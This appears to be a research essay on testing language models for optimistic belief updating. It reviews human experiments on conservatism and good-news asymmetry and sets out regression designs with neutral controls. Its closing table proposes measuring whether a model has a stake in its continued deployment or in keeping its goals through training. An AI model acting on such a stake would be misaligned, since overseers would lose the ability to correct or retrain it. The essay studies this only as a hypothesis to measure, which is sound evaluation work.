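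The design also separated the effect of good news from the effect of news that confirms a prior belief. For a participant who expects a low rank, winning a comparison is good news that contradicts the belief, and losing is bad news that supports it. Eil and Rao found that agreement with the prior had no effect by itself. Mobius and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the asymmetry among their students was not obviously larger in those who began with more confidence.

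These results do not translate directly into β_F and β_U. Suppose Bayes' rule requires three participants to lower their estimates by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 ranks after bad news, and each lowers theirs by exactly 1. The average revision is correct, but the revisions do not vary with the strength of the evidence. A regression with a constant term would therefore give a slope of zero, while one without, like the log-odds regression, would give a weight of 0.86. Neglecting the strength of bad news is therefore different from moving too little in response to it. Mobius and colleagues could not have detected such neglect, because all of their reports were equally strong.

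## Has the human asymmetry held up?

Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the asymmetry that Mobius and colleagues found, although the conservatism has held up much better. In *Belief updating*, Kai Barron reviewed the economics literature and found three papers reporting a stronger response to good news, three reporting a stronger response to bad news, and five, including his own, reporting no difference. Grossman and Owens published one of the null results in 2012, from an experiment on people's beliefs about their absolute test scores. Cavalan, de Gardelle and Vergnaud replicated it in 2023.

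### Feedback about ability

Ertaç (2011), in *Does self-relevance affect information processing?*, compared feedback on people's own performance with a statistical problem of the same structure. Her participants gave bad news about themselves more weight than good news. But her feedback concerned three possible outcomes, instead of the two in the robots' reports, and some messages revealed with certainty whether one of the three was true. L is infinite for those messages, so her results don't translate into β_F and β_U.

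*Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait* (Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele, 2018) followed the original design more closely. At Aarhus University in Denmark, 297 students took tests of pattern recognition, anagrams and arithmetic. After each test they received six reports on whether they had scored in the top half of a group of eight, and each report had a 70% chance of being right.

Both evidence weights were far below 1, but the asymmetry depended on which answers the researchers counted. When they included answers that moved in the wrong direction, the weights were 0.358 for favourable reports and 0.254 for unfavourable ones. When they dropped every test on which a student gave such an answer, the weights were 0.404 and 0.398. The difference between the second pair of weights has a p-value of 0.76, which implies a standard error of about 0.02, small enough to rule out the original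 estimate of 0.068.

Students changed their answers in the wrong direction after about 10% of reports, and did so roughly twice as often after bad news as after good. These changes lower β_U in particular. Careless mistakes should be equally common after both kinds of report, so Buser and colleagues suspect that some of the wrong-direction answers were self-serving. If so, dropping them removes part of the bias under study. However, students were also about 6 percentage points more likely to leave their answers unchanged after good news, which a simple preference for good news doesn't explain.

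Because each student took three tests, Buser and colleagues could check whether the biases were stable. Students who were unusually conservative on one test tended to be so on the others, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.37. The correlations for asymmetry ranged from −0.04 to 0.15. Students were somewhat more conservative on tests they considered relevant to their field of study, but no more asymmetric.

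### An asymmetry about dice

*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) used several neutral controls instead of one. Its 326 participants at New York University judged the probability of four events. These were scoring in the top 15% on a quiz, correctly guessing the temperature on a past day, and two particular results of dice rolls. For each event, participants had a 50% chance of drawing a token that made the event worth $80 to them if it had occurred. They then received three reports on whether it had occurred, each right two thirds of the time.

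Participants gave more weight to reports that an event had not occurred than to reports that it had. Where they had a stake, either the $80 or their own quiz result, the weights were 0.782 for negative reports and 0.594 for positive ones. The asymmetry was slightly larger where they had no stake (0.812 and 0.576), which suggests that pessimism does not explain it.

Coutts found a larger negative asymmetry for two dice events (−0.345 and −0.482), which have no bearing on self-image, than for participants judging their own quiz result (−0.244). The 30% of participants he assigned to judge another person's result instead had an asymmetry of only −0.023. Without the dice events, the quiz comparison could have misled him into concluding that people are harsh on themselves.

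The order and mix of reports may explain much of this. The events were rare, so 63% of the reports were negative, and participants tended to discount a report that disagreed with the others. In the final round, people who had seen one positive and two negative reports had weights of 0.305 for positive reports and 0.967 for negative ones. For people who had seen two positive reports and one negative, the weights were 0.863 for positive reports and 0.557 for negative ones. An uneven mix of good and bad news can therefore create an asymmetry even when people have no stake in the outcome. Coutts noticed this pattern only after the experiment and does not regard it as conclusive, partly because people who had seen different reports also had different priors.

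Stakes may still have an effect despite his results. The asymmetry was about 0.05 more favourable with a stake than without one, and the p-value of 0.55 implies a standard error of about 0.08, so a true effect as large as the original 0.068 is well within the margin of error.

The conservatism came, unexpectedly, from the 41% of reports after which participants left their answer unchanged. Coutts found no conservatism in the answers they did revise. An average weight of 0.6 or 0.8 can therefore result from a mix of full updates and no updates.

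### Stakes that are only financial

Barron's experiment used a judgement that had no bearing on participants' self-image. In London and Berlin, 222 participants judged whether a computer was drawing balls from an urn with five blue and three red balls or from one with three blue and five red. He told them the prior, which ranged from 1/6 to 5/6, and showed them five draws. Two groups received £10 if the balls came from the mostly blue urn and £0.10 otherwise. A third group received £0.10 in either case.

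Paying people for both accuracy and the outcome gives them a reason to misreport. Someone who will win £10 if the urn is mostly blue can hedge by understating that probability, which raises the accuracy payment if the urn is mostly red. Barron measured this distortion by having participants report known probabilities under the same payment rules, then used it to correct their other answers. The correction shifted the answers but hardly changed the weights, probably because hedging had lowered priors and posteriors by similar amounts.

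The table compares the three experiments that used the regression. Barron's figures use corrected answers and instrumental variables. For neutral conditions, β_F is the weight on signals for the outcome that would have been favourable if there had been a stake.

| Experiment and condition | Signal is right | δ | β_F | β_U | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buser and colleagues, wrong-direction answers included | 70% | 0.860 | 0.358 | 0.254 | 0.104 |
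| Buser and colleagues, tests with such answers dropped | 70% | 0.951 | 0.404 | 0.398 | 0.006 |
| Coutts, stake | 67% | 0.918 | 0.594 | 0.782 | −0.189 |
| Coutts, no stake | 67% | 0.907 | 0.576 | 0.812 | −0.236 |
| *Belief updating*, £10 stake, payments shown combined | 62.5% | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.12 | −0.10 |
| *Belief updating*, £10 stake, payments shown separately | 62.5% | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 0.03 |
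| *Belief updating*, no stake | 62.5% | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.16 | −0.07 |

None of Barron's asymmetries is statistically significant. His participants were not conservative either, but his signals were weak. The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card experiment gives a weight of 1.03 for a signal that is right 62.5% of the time, so the lack of conservatism is about what a neutral task should produce.

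Barron also tested for asymmetry without the regression. A prior of 1/6 for the mostly blue urn followed by a blue ball is the mirror image of a prior of 5/6 for the same urn followed by a red ball. Anyone who treats the colours alike should give the mostly blue urn in the first case the same probability as the mostly red urn in the second, even if they don't follow Bayes' rule. He made 45 comparisons of equivalent problems, within and between groups, and none showed a significant difference.

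### Why the results might differ

Experiments with purely financial stakes have generally found no preference for good news. Results are mixed in experiments about people's own abilities, where self-image could create such a preference. The method of asking for probabilities doesn't explain the mixed results, because Mobius and colleagues, Buser and colleagues, and Coutts all used versions of the crossover mechanism and reached three different conclusions.

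In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Drobner (2020) proposed that people favour good news only if they don't expect to learn the truth soon. A flattering belief gives little pleasure if the experimenter is about to contradict it. He ranked 200 participants in groups of four by their scores on an intelligence quiz. He told half that they would learn their rank at the end, and the other half that they would not. Each then learned whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group.

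Drobner regressed the change in each person's expected rank on the change that Bayes' rule required. Among people who would not learn their rank, the slope was 0.665 after good news and 0.076 after bad news. Among those who would learn it, the slopes were 0.530 and 0.645. The regression with the 0.076 slope has a constant of 0.317, so people who would not learn their rank responded to bad news by lowering their estimate by about a third of a rank, almost regardless of how strong the news was. Eil and Rao's participants responded to bad news in much the same way.

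Each slope was estimated from only 50 people. The difference between good and bad news was 0.589 in one group and −0.115 in the other, a gap of about 0.70. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.39 for this gap, so it is not quite significant at the 5% level. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reproduced all of Drobner's results from his data. But when they excluded people who had made fundamental updating errors, several of the main estimates were no longer statistically significant, possibly because the sample was much smaller.

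Drobner's idea also can't yet explain the earlier disagreements. Of the eight economics studies he reviewed, only Coutts's told participants explicitly that they would learn the truth. One of the others, by Florian Zimmermann, found no asymmetry at first but an optimistic one later, as people managed to suppress negative feedback. Experiments that collect a new probability immediately after each report would miss this kind of effect.

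Another possibility is that good news matters only when the belief is useful to the person. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2020) tested whether pleasantness alone leads to motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in favour of a preferred conclusion. More than 1,500 Americans gave median guesses for figures such as the survival rate of children with leukaemia, so that they thought the true figure was equally likely to be higher or lower. They then received a message that the true figure was higher, or that it was lower, than their guess. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they estimated the probability that the source was always right.

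Since participants considered both answers equally likely, the message gave them no information about which source had sent it. Any difference in trust between good and bad news was therefore a bias. Thaler found almost no bias towards good news, which participants rated 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news (standard error 0.7). But they rated news that favoured their political party 5.3 points more likely to be true, and news that they had performed better than expected 8.5 points more likely. In a separate survey, most people expected all three kinds of good news to make others happier. Thaler concludes that happiness is not enough to distort judgement, and that a belief may also have to serve a purpose, such as protecting a person's self-image or helping them persuade others.

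The 8.5-point result (standard error 2.7) is evidence that people favour good news about themselves. But it measures trust in a source of unknown reliability, whereas the regression measures responses to a signal of known reliability. People may find it easier to favour good news when they have to judge its reliability themselves.

### The dispute over life risks

Psychologists have reported much more consistent results. In 2011 Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked people how likely they were to experience events such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery, told them how common each event was, and asked again. People revised their answers more when the news was good. Drobner lists 15 studies in psychology and neuroscience, and 14 of them found optimistic updating. The studies used much the same method, however, so a flaw in it could affect them all.

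The exception was a 2016 paper by Shah, Harris and colleagues, who argued that the method produces an asymmetry even in people who update rationally. A person's own risk depends on the base rate, which is how common the event is, and on personal information such as family history. In odds form:

own odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of personal information

Learning the true base rate changes only the first factor. Suppose two people both think 30% of the population will get a disease. One person's personal information has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and the other's has a ratio of 3. The table shows how each would apply Bayes' rule.

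| Person | First estimate of own risk | After learning that the base rate is 20% | After learning that it is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 12.5% | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| Higher risk | 56.3% | 42.9% | 66.7% |

The original method classified news by comparing the true base rate with the person's estimate of their own risk. Both base rates are above the lower-risk person's estimate of 12.5%, so both count as bad news, even though 20% is lower than the base rate that person expected. This person's estimate falls by 4.8 points after the 20% figure and rises by 5.7 after the other, so the average response to "bad news" is only 0.4 points. Both base rates count as good news for the higher-risk person, whose average response is 1.5 points, so the method makes the two people appear optimistic even though both are perfect Bayesians.

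Comparing the true base rate with the one each person expected corrects the classification but leaves a smaller asymmetry. Good news then moves the two people by an average of 9.1 points and bad news by 8.0, because lowering the base rate from 30% to 20% changes the log-odds by 0.54, while raising it from 30% to 40% changes them by only 0.44.

Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias survived three robustness tests. In the same year, Marks and Baines reported optimistic updating about pleasant events as well. This evidence is useful because a lower base rate is bad news when the event is pleasant, so the effect in the last example would make people look pessimistic.

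Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, asked 27 participants to estimate the base rates of 80 unpleasant events and their own risk of each. They then showed participants invented base rates that were above or below their estimates by similar amounts. Participants changed their estimates of their own risk by 7.5 points after good news and 6.5 after bad, and a Bayesian model with a bias towards good news fitted their answers better than one without it.

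In the published averages, good and bad news both had a strength of about 0.56, and participants' log-odds moved by about 0.32 for good news and 0.27 for bad. This gives rough evidence weights of 0.57 and 0.48, which indicate both conservatism and a favourable asymmetry. But the invented base rates averaged 34% for good news and 59% for bad. Participants may reasonably have doubted that these misfortunes were so common, in which case they were right to give the bad news less weight. The experiment had no neutral condition to separate such doubts from a preference for good news.

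### Choosing a baseline for language models

Conservatism will probably be easier to find than asymmetry in language models, at least when signals are fairly strong. The human experiments give no firm basis for predicting the direction of an asymmetry, so a test should be able to detect one in either direction.

Researchers should also estimate the asymmetry in the neutral condition instead of assuming it is zero. The effect of a stake is the asymmetry with the stake minus the asymmetry without it. For Coutts's participants, that effect is about 0.05, although the asymmetry with a stake was −0.189. In the robot comparison by Mobius and colleagues, the effect is close to zero in the strictest sample.

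For this subtraction to work, the two conditions should match in priors, signal strengths and the order of the signals, with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable signals. Using several neutral tasks is safer, since Coutts's estimates without personal relevance ranged from −0.48 for dice to −0.02 for another person's quiz result. Researchers should also report results with and without answers that move in the wrong direction, since this choice alone changed the asymmetry from 0.104 to 0.006 in Buser and colleagues' study.

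## Why must conservatism be estimated before asymmetry is tested?

A model that updates too little in both directions can look biased towards good news even if it treats good and bad news identically. Suppose a model gives its code a 50% chance of working, and the checker that is right 75% of the time returns three fails and one pass. A Bayesian would end at 10%. A model that gives every verdict a weight of 0.336, the midpoint of the two weights that Mobius and colleagues estimated, would end at 32%, so it would look biased towards good news. After three passes and one fail, the same model would end at 68% instead of 90% and look biased towards bad news.

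Mobius and colleagues call people overconfident if they rate their chances higher than a Bayesian would after starting with the same prior and seeing the same signals. By that definition, a conservative updater becomes overconfident whenever most of the news is bad.

### Asymmetry as one extra term

Rewriting the split regression separates the two biases. Let b be the mean of β_F and β_U, and let A be the asymmetry, β_F − β_U. Then, with the prior and posterior in log-odds:

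posterior = δ × prior + b × L + (A/2) × |L| + error

For a favourable signal, L equals |L|, so the total weight is b + A/2, which is β_F. For an unfavourable signal, L equals −|L|, so the total weight is b − A/2, which is β_U. The term b × L raises the belief after good news and lowers it after bad news, while (A/2) × |L| moves it in the same direction after both. A positive asymmetry therefore pushes the belief towards the favourable outcome after every signal, in proportion to the signal's strength.

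The least-squares weights from the quiz experiment, 0.370 and 0.302, give b = 0.336 and A = 0.068. Each report moves the log-odds up or down by 0.369, and the asymmetry adds 0.037 in both cases. Because that addition is a tenth of 0.369, a small error in the rest of the equation can hide a real asymmetry or create a false one.

Setting A to zero turns the split regression into the pooled one. The two are therefore nested, and we can test for asymmetry by checking whether the extra term improves the fit. Less detailed comparisons can't test for asymmetry. When Mobius and colleagues compared students' log-odds directly with the Bayesian ones, they found a correlation of 0.57. That rules out perfect updating, but it doesn't show whether the students neglected their priors, updated too little or favoured good news.

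Assuming that b is 1, as Bayes' rule requires, can produce a large false asymmetry. In Coutts's experiment, 63% of the reports were negative. Suppose an updater receives that mixture, starting from 50% each time, and gives every signal a weight of 0.336, so that its true A is zero. It moves too little after every signal, and because most signals are unfavourable, it ends above the Bayesian answer on average. An analyst who fixed b at 1 and attributed the remaining error to asymmetry would estimate A at about 0.35, five times the figure from the quiz experiment.

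### The order of tests

The analysis therefore has three steps:

1. Fit the regression without the asymmetry term, and estimate δ and b.
2. Check whether this general model has the right form. For example, the evidence weight may depend on the strength of the signal or on whether the signal agrees with the prior. Add terms for any such pattern.
3. Add the asymmetry term and estimate all the coefficients again, together.

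The last step estimates all the coefficients again because the earlier estimate of b can absorb part of an asymmetry when favourable and unfavourable signals are not equally common. If 90% of the signals were unfavourable and the analyst kept b at its earlier value, the estimate of A would be only 36% of its true value. With equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable signals of each strength, L and |L| are uncorrelated, so b absorbs none of the asymmetry.

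An analyst can choose the form of the general model using only answers from a neutral control. The choice then can't depend, even by accident, on whether it makes an asymmetry in the main task appear or disappear.

### Drift

Drift is a constant shift towards one outcome, whatever the signal. For instance, a person might give a slightly higher number each time they answer the same question. Mobius and colleagues left a constant out of their regression because every report was either favourable or unfavourable, so the two evidence terms already captured any constant shift. All their reports had the same strength, ln 3, so (A/2) × |L| is also a constant.

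Their least-squares estimates can therefore be read in two ways. In one, students gave favourable reports a weight of 0.370 and unfavourable ones 0.302. In the other, they gave all reports a weight of 0.336 and added about 0.037 to their log-odds each time they answered, or roughly 0.9 percentage points from a starting belief of 50%. Both readings predict exactly the same answer from every student, including a rise of about 4 percentage points among those who received two reports of each kind, so even that group's answers can't show which reading is right.

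Signals of several strengths can. An asymmetry of 0.068 adds 0.014 to the log-odds after a signal that is right 60% of the time, 0.037 at 75% and 0.075 at 90%, whereas a drift adds the same amount to all three. The regression then needs a constant, c:

posterior = c + δ × prior + b × L + (A/2) × |L| + error

In a paper on a different pair of weights, Shavit gives the general condition that an experimenter can estimate two weights separately only if the design can change one weight's variable without changing the other's. Here, changing the signal strength changes |L| but not the constant.

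The signal strengths should be far apart, because an experiment with similar strengths could easily miss a real asymmetry. With equal numbers of 60%, 75% and 90% signals, adding the constant roughly doubles the standard error of A. With 70%, 75% and 80% signals, it multiplies the standard error by about five, because |L| is then nearly constant itself.

Signals with a strength of zero measure drift more directly, since only the constant and the prior remain in the equation. But the urn participants in *Fooling Yourself* sometimes returned to 50% after an uninformative white ball, and from a prior of 70% such a return looks like a drift of −0.85. The average change after an uninformative signal was 14 percentage points for a clue in a detective story, 10 points for a white ball and 5 points for an explicit message that there was no new information. Returns to exactly 50% almost disappeared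 with the explicit message, so it is the best choice for measuring drift.

Uninformative signals can also be favourable or unfavourable. *Fooling Yourself* cites a 2025 study by Kieren and Weber in which people revised their beliefs after uninformative signals, and the direction depended on whether the signal was good or bad. A message with no content avoids this problem too.

### Priors that lean one way

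Base-rate neglect imitates asymmetry if the analyst fixes δ at 1 and most priors are on the same side of 50%. Suppose an updater has a true δ of 0.8, weighs good and bad news correctly, and always starts from 70%, which is 0.847 in log-odds. It loses a fifth of that, 0.169, at every update, so its weight on a signal that is right 75% of the time appears to be 0.85 after good news and 1.15 after bad. The false asymmetry is −0.31. In general, when δ is the only error and all the priors are equal:

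false asymmetry = −2 × (1 − δ) × prior / |L|

Weaker signals make the apparent asymmetry worse, because the loss from the prior stays the same while the movement from the evidence shrinks. With signals that are right 60% of the time, the same updater would appear to have an asymmetry of −0.84.

Mobius and colleagues fixed δ at 1 when they compared students' updates about themselves with updates about a robot. Their least-squares estimate of δ from the main experiment was 0.924. If that was the true value, a student who started at 60% would show a false asymmetry of about −0.06, almost as large as the effect the researchers were looking for. Because the robot's chances closely matched the student's own confidence, the error should be similar in both tasks and mostly cancel when one asymmetry is subtracted from the other, but it remains in each asymmetry taken alone.

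Estimating δ freely solves the problem only if the priors vary. If every prior is 70%, δ × prior is a constant, and base-rate neglect can't be distinguished from drift. Mirrored priors, in which every 70% has a matching 30%, protect better. From 30%, the same updater shows a false asymmetry of +0.31, which cancels the opposite error from 70% even if the estimate of δ is wrong, for example because of noise in the reported priors.

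Priors that fall mostly on one side of 50% cause a different problem if the updater gives extra weight to signals that agree with its prior. Suppose these signals get a weight of 0.8 and contrary signals 0.6. If every prior is above 50%, every favourable signal agrees with the prior and every unfavourable one contradicts it, so the regression shows a false asymmetry of 0.2. If 70% of the priors are above 50%, and favourable and unfavourable signals are equally common at each prior, the false asymmetry is 0.08. It is zero only when half the priors are above 50% and half are below.

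An agreement term deals with this directly. Let s be 1 when the prior is above 50% and −1 when it is below, and let G be the weight on agreeing signals minus the weight on contrary ones. The term to add is:

(G/2) × s × |L|

When every prior is above 50%, s is always 1, and this term differs from the asymmetry term only in its coefficient. The regression can therefore separate agreement from valence only if the data include priors both above and below 50%.

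The economists Charness and Dave used a similar method in a 2017 experiment with signals that were right 70% of the time. They added separate terms for confirming and contrary signals, and found that people overreacted to evidence that supported their current view. Neither Mobius and colleagues nor Eil and Rao found such an effect, so an experimenter can't assume it is present or absent.

The priors should also vary in their distance from 50%. Base-rate neglect pulls beliefs towards 50% and the agreement effect pushes them away from it, so one can mask the other. For example, if all priors are 70% or 30% and all signals are right 75% of the time, an updater with δ = 0.8 and G = 0.2 gives exactly the same answers as one with δ = 0.93 and no agreement effect.

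### Unequal signal strengths

Dividing each movement by its own L makes signals of different strengths comparable only if the evidence weight is the same at every strength. In the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, the weight varied with signal strength.

For example, a strict checker might pass half of all working code but only 10% of broken code. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and a strength of 1.61, while a fail has a strength of 0.59. On the fitted curve from the card experiment, a pass gets a weight of 0.79 and a fail gets 1.00, so the false asymmetry is −0.21. A lenient checker with the two strengths reversed gives +0.21. A team using the lenient checker might conclude that the model favours good news about its own code, even though an average participant in the card experiment would have given the same answers.

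These figures may be too small, because the curve was steeper when the two suits carried different amounts of information, as a pass and a fail do here.

The simplest remedy is to use each signal strength equally often for good and bad news. A checker that is equally reliable on working and broken code does this automatically. If the experimenter has to use unequal signals, the regression can have a separate b for each strength, but at least some strengths must occur with both valences. If all the strong signals are favourable and all the weak ones are unfavourable, no analysis can separate the effect of strength from that of valence.

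### Rare events and percentage points

Percentage points are most compressed near 0% and 100%, which can make people look optimistic in studies of life risks. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) used simulations in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* to support their argument that this apparent optimism is a statistical artefact. According to Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*, their explanation is that unpleasant events tend to be uncommon.

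The two Bayesians in the earlier example, who expected a disease to affect 30% of the population, responded slightly more to good news than to bad. The gap widens for rarer diseases. If they expect 15% instead, learning that the true figure is 5% lowers their estimates of their own risk by an average of 12.4 points, while learning that it is 25% raises them by 9.9. In log-odds, the fall is 1.21 and the rise is 0.64, so the good news is nearly twice as strong.

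For pleasant events, the same compression should make people look pessimistic, and Shah and colleagues did report such a reversal. Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that methodological mistakes could explain it. They also reported that people in their own experiment updated optimistically about both pleasant and unpleasant events.

Log-odds remove the compression only if the experimenter also knows how strong each signal is for each person. Shah and colleagues concluded that none of the tests of optimistic updating about life risks then available was robust, and that every technique had important weaknesses. When the signal comes from a checker of known reliability, the experimenter knows its strength.

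### Mirrored pairs and swapped outcomes

Some comparisons guard against several of these errors at once, even if the analyst doesn't know the exact form of the general model. One is the mirrored pair, which Mobius and colleagues and Barron both used. For example, an updater gets a prior of 70% and a pass, and on another occasion a prior of 30% and a fail from the same checker. If it treats the two outcomes alike, its answers add up to 100%, however conservative it is. With the weights from the quiz experiment and δ = 1, the answers are 77.8% and 23.5%, which add up to 101.3%.

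Base-rate neglect, extra weight on agreeing signals and weights that vary with strength all affect both halves of the pair equally, so they cancel. So does the compression of percentage points. Drift doesn't cancel. In log-odds, the two answers add up to:

2c + A × |L|

The gap Mobius and colleagues found between matched students is therefore good evidence against most of the imitations, but drift could still explain it. Barron's null result is evidence against both drift and asymmetry in his task, unless the two offset each other.

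Mirrored pairs also can't show whether an updater is responding to good news or to a label. A language model might react more strongly to the word "pass" than to the word "fail" no matter whose code is under test. To test this, the experimenter can change which outcome is favourable while keeping the question, the priors and the signals the same. For example, the model could first judge code that it wrote, and then code that it has publicly predicted will break, so that a fail confirms its prediction.

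Suppose the label adds 0.2 to the weight on "pass" compared with "fail", and a real preference for good news adds 0.068 to the weight on favourable signals. The measured asymmetry is then 0.268 when a pass is favourable and −0.132 when a fail is favourable. The average of the two is 0.068, the effect of the preference, and half their difference is 0.2, the effect of the label.

The table lists the errors that each design removes, assuming that the signals are independent of one another and that the analyst averages the asymmetry over both versions of a swapped design.

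| Source of false asymmetry | Several strengths and a constant | Mirrored pairs of equal strength | Swapping the favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift towards a label, such as "works" | Removed | Remains | Removed |
| Drift towards whichever outcome is favourable | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| Base-rate neglect with δ fixed at 1 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Unmatched strengths | Remains | Removed | Removed |
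| Extra weight on agreeing signals | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| Changes in percentage points | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| Stronger response to one label | Remains | Remains | Removed |

A swapped design with several signal strengths and a constant covers every row. It is hard to carry out because the two versions must differ only in the stake, and a model may have other reasons to treat its own code differently from code it has criticised.

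### Comparing the self and neutral conditions

A neutral control works on the same principle as swapping, but removes the model's stake instead of reversing it. The model judges code written by another model, with the same checker, priors and signals. Any asymmetry that comes from the labels, the strengths or the response scale should appear in both conditions, so the analyst subtracts the control's asymmetry from the asymmetry measured when the model has a stake.

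A single regression can estimate this difference along with its standard error. Let "self" be 1 when the model judges its own code and 0 when it judges another model's:

posterior = c + δ × prior + b × L + (A/2) × |L| + self × [c′ + δ′ × prior + b′ × L + (A′/2) × |L|] + error

The coefficients without a prime describe the neutral condition, and those with a prime describe how the stake changes them. A′ is the asymmetry in the self condition minus the asymmetry in the neutral one, and b′ is the same difference for b. Leaving out the other primed terms would bring back the earlier problems, because a difference in δ between the conditions could then appear as a difference in asymmetry. The subtraction makes the estimate less precise. If a fixed number of answers is divided equally between the conditions, the standard error of A′ is twice that of an asymmetry estimated from the same number of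 answers in a single condition.

Psychologists disagree about whether people show an asymmetry on neutral tasks. *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reported that, for life events people rated as neither good nor bad, they changed their estimates more when an event turned out to be less likely than they had thought than when it turned out to be more likely. If so, a similar asymmetry for unpleasant events would not be evidence of optimism.

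In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment. They asked 100 people about 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and analysed only the events each person rated as neutral. The true probabilities ranged from 10% to 70%, and people could answer between 3% and 77%. Both ranges are centred on 40%, so people had equal room to be wrong in either direction. They responded about equally to higher and lower figures (p = 0.74).

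Their reanalysis is less conclusive than their title. They applied four measures to the pooled data from all of Burton and colleagues' experiments. One showed a clear asymmetry (p = 0.001), and the other three had p-values of 0.06 or 0.07. These results only weakly support Burton and colleagues, but they don't show that the effect is absent.

Garrett and Sharot argue that changes to the response scale and to the mix of probabilities can create false asymmetries, and that these changes partly explain the original result. If they are right, a neutral control is useful only when it has the same scale and mix as the main task. Otherwise it measures a different artefact.

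### When conservatism is itself motivated

This approach treats conservatism as a general error to estimate before looking for a motive. But in the theory by Mobius and colleagues, conservatism is itself motivated, because it limits the harmful mistakes that asymmetry alone would cause. They call the two biases complementary in the published version of their paper. An analyst who dismissed conservatism as error could therefore discard one of the two signs of self-serving beliefs.

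In a balanced design, the estimates of b and A are independent, so estimating b does not by itself remove anything from A. But an analyst who reports only A may misinterpret the results by ignoring a difference in b between the self and neutral conditions. The sign of b′ matters as much as the sign of A′, because ordinary misjudgement of the evidence should reduce b about equally in both conditions, whereas motivated conservatism should reduce it only when the model or person has a stake.

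The theory also implies that A can be a misleading measure of how strong a motive is. Mobius and colleagues describe a strategy that becomes as good as any other when the number of signals, T, is large. If signals are right 75% of the time, the strategy gives good news a weight of T^−θ, where θ is between 1/2 and 1, and bad news a third of that weight. If θ is 0.6, the weights are 0.251 and 0.084 for ten signals, so A is 0.167. For 100 signals they are 0.063 and 0.021, and A is only 0.042, even though the person is just as keen to preserve a flattering belief and the ratio of the weights is still three to one.

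Dividing A by b gives a relative asymmetry that doesn't shrink in this way. It equals 1 for both sets of weights in the last example. Applied to the robot comparison by Mobius and colleagues, the two measures lead to different conclusions:

| Students included | b, self | b, robot | A, self minus robot | A/b, self | A/b, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least once, never the wrong way | 0.378 | 0.737 | −0.006 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
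| Also those who never moved | 0.295 | 0.527 | 0.009 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Everyone | 0.207 | 0.233 | −0.064 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

In the first two samples, the stake nearly doubles the relative asymmetry, A/b, as the theory predicts, but barely changes A. With everyone included, both measures are larger for the robot. An experimenter should therefore choose between A and A/b before seeing the results. A/b is also unstable when b is small, because a slight error in b then changes the ratio a lot.

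Drift can also be motivated. A person might raise their opinion of themselves a little every time they think about it, without misreading any evidence. Adding a constant to the regression moves this effect out of A and into the constant, which is correct if the question is how people weigh evidence. But if the drift appears only in the self condition, c′ will be positive, which suggests a self-serving belief even when A′ is zero.

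## What counts as favourable news for a language model?

To run the split regression, researchers have to specify which direction is good news for every signal. In studies of people, they can start from common knowledge about what people want, and Thaler checked his classification with a survey. But there is no agreed list of what is good for a language model.

If an analyst labels the wrong outcome as favourable, β_F and β_U are swapped, and an asymmetry of 0.068 becomes −0.068. If the label is wrong for a fraction q of the answers and the signals are balanced, the estimated asymmetry is (1 − 2q) times the true one. A true asymmetry of 0.068 would be estimated as 0.041 with a fifth of the labels wrong, and as zero with half of them wrong.

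An outcome can be favourable in this sense even if the model feels nothing. The regression needs only a preference, meaning that the model reliably chooses the outcome over its opposite when the other consequences are equal. Language models might also have states with the same causes and effects as pleasure and displeasure, conscious or not. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) concludes that experiments have not yet distinguished such states from preferences, value judgements, beliefs about feelings or role-play.

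### Eight possible stakes

The table gives an example item for each of eight outcomes in which a model might have a stake. Every signal is equally reliable in both directions, so the likelihood ratio for an unfavourable signal is the inverse of the ratio for the corresponding favourable one.

| Possible stake | Question for the model | Favourable signal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer being right | Was its answer to a yes-or-no medical question correct? | A reviewer who is right 80% of the time agrees | 4 |
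| Ability relative to other models | Did it score in the top half of 20 models? | A report that is right 75% of the time says yes | 3 |
| Safety or honesty | Were its answers in a past test honest? | An audit that is right 80% of the time says yes | 4 |
| Developer's standing | Did its developer win a confidential legal case? | A journalist who is right 70% of the time says yes | 2.33 |
| Continued deployment | Has a company decided to keep using it? | A memo that is right 75% of the time says yes | 3 |
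| Keeping its goals through training | Will the next round of training leave a certain preference unchanged? | A forecast that is right two thirds of the time says yes | 2 |
| An outcome it prefers in forced choices | Is its next task of a kind it usually chooses? | A label that is right 90% of the time says yes | 9 |
| A payoff assigned in the prompt | Is an urn mostly blue, if the user will donate to charity when it is? | A blue ball, where five of the eight balls have the majority colour | 1.67 |

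The most obvious favourable news for a model is that its answer was right, but users also want correct answers and training rewards them. A better test would offer the model a choice that affects nobody else, such as whether to use its last step to correct a practice answer that the experimenter will delete. In an experiment that Williams reviews, Han and colleagues trained a small model to move through a text maze where one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. This training produced a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that also tracked whether it answered unrelated questions correctly. Strengthening the "failure" end of the pattern made the model's wording more negative and lowered its stated confidence. The pattern might mark success as desirable, or it might just estimate whether the answer is right.

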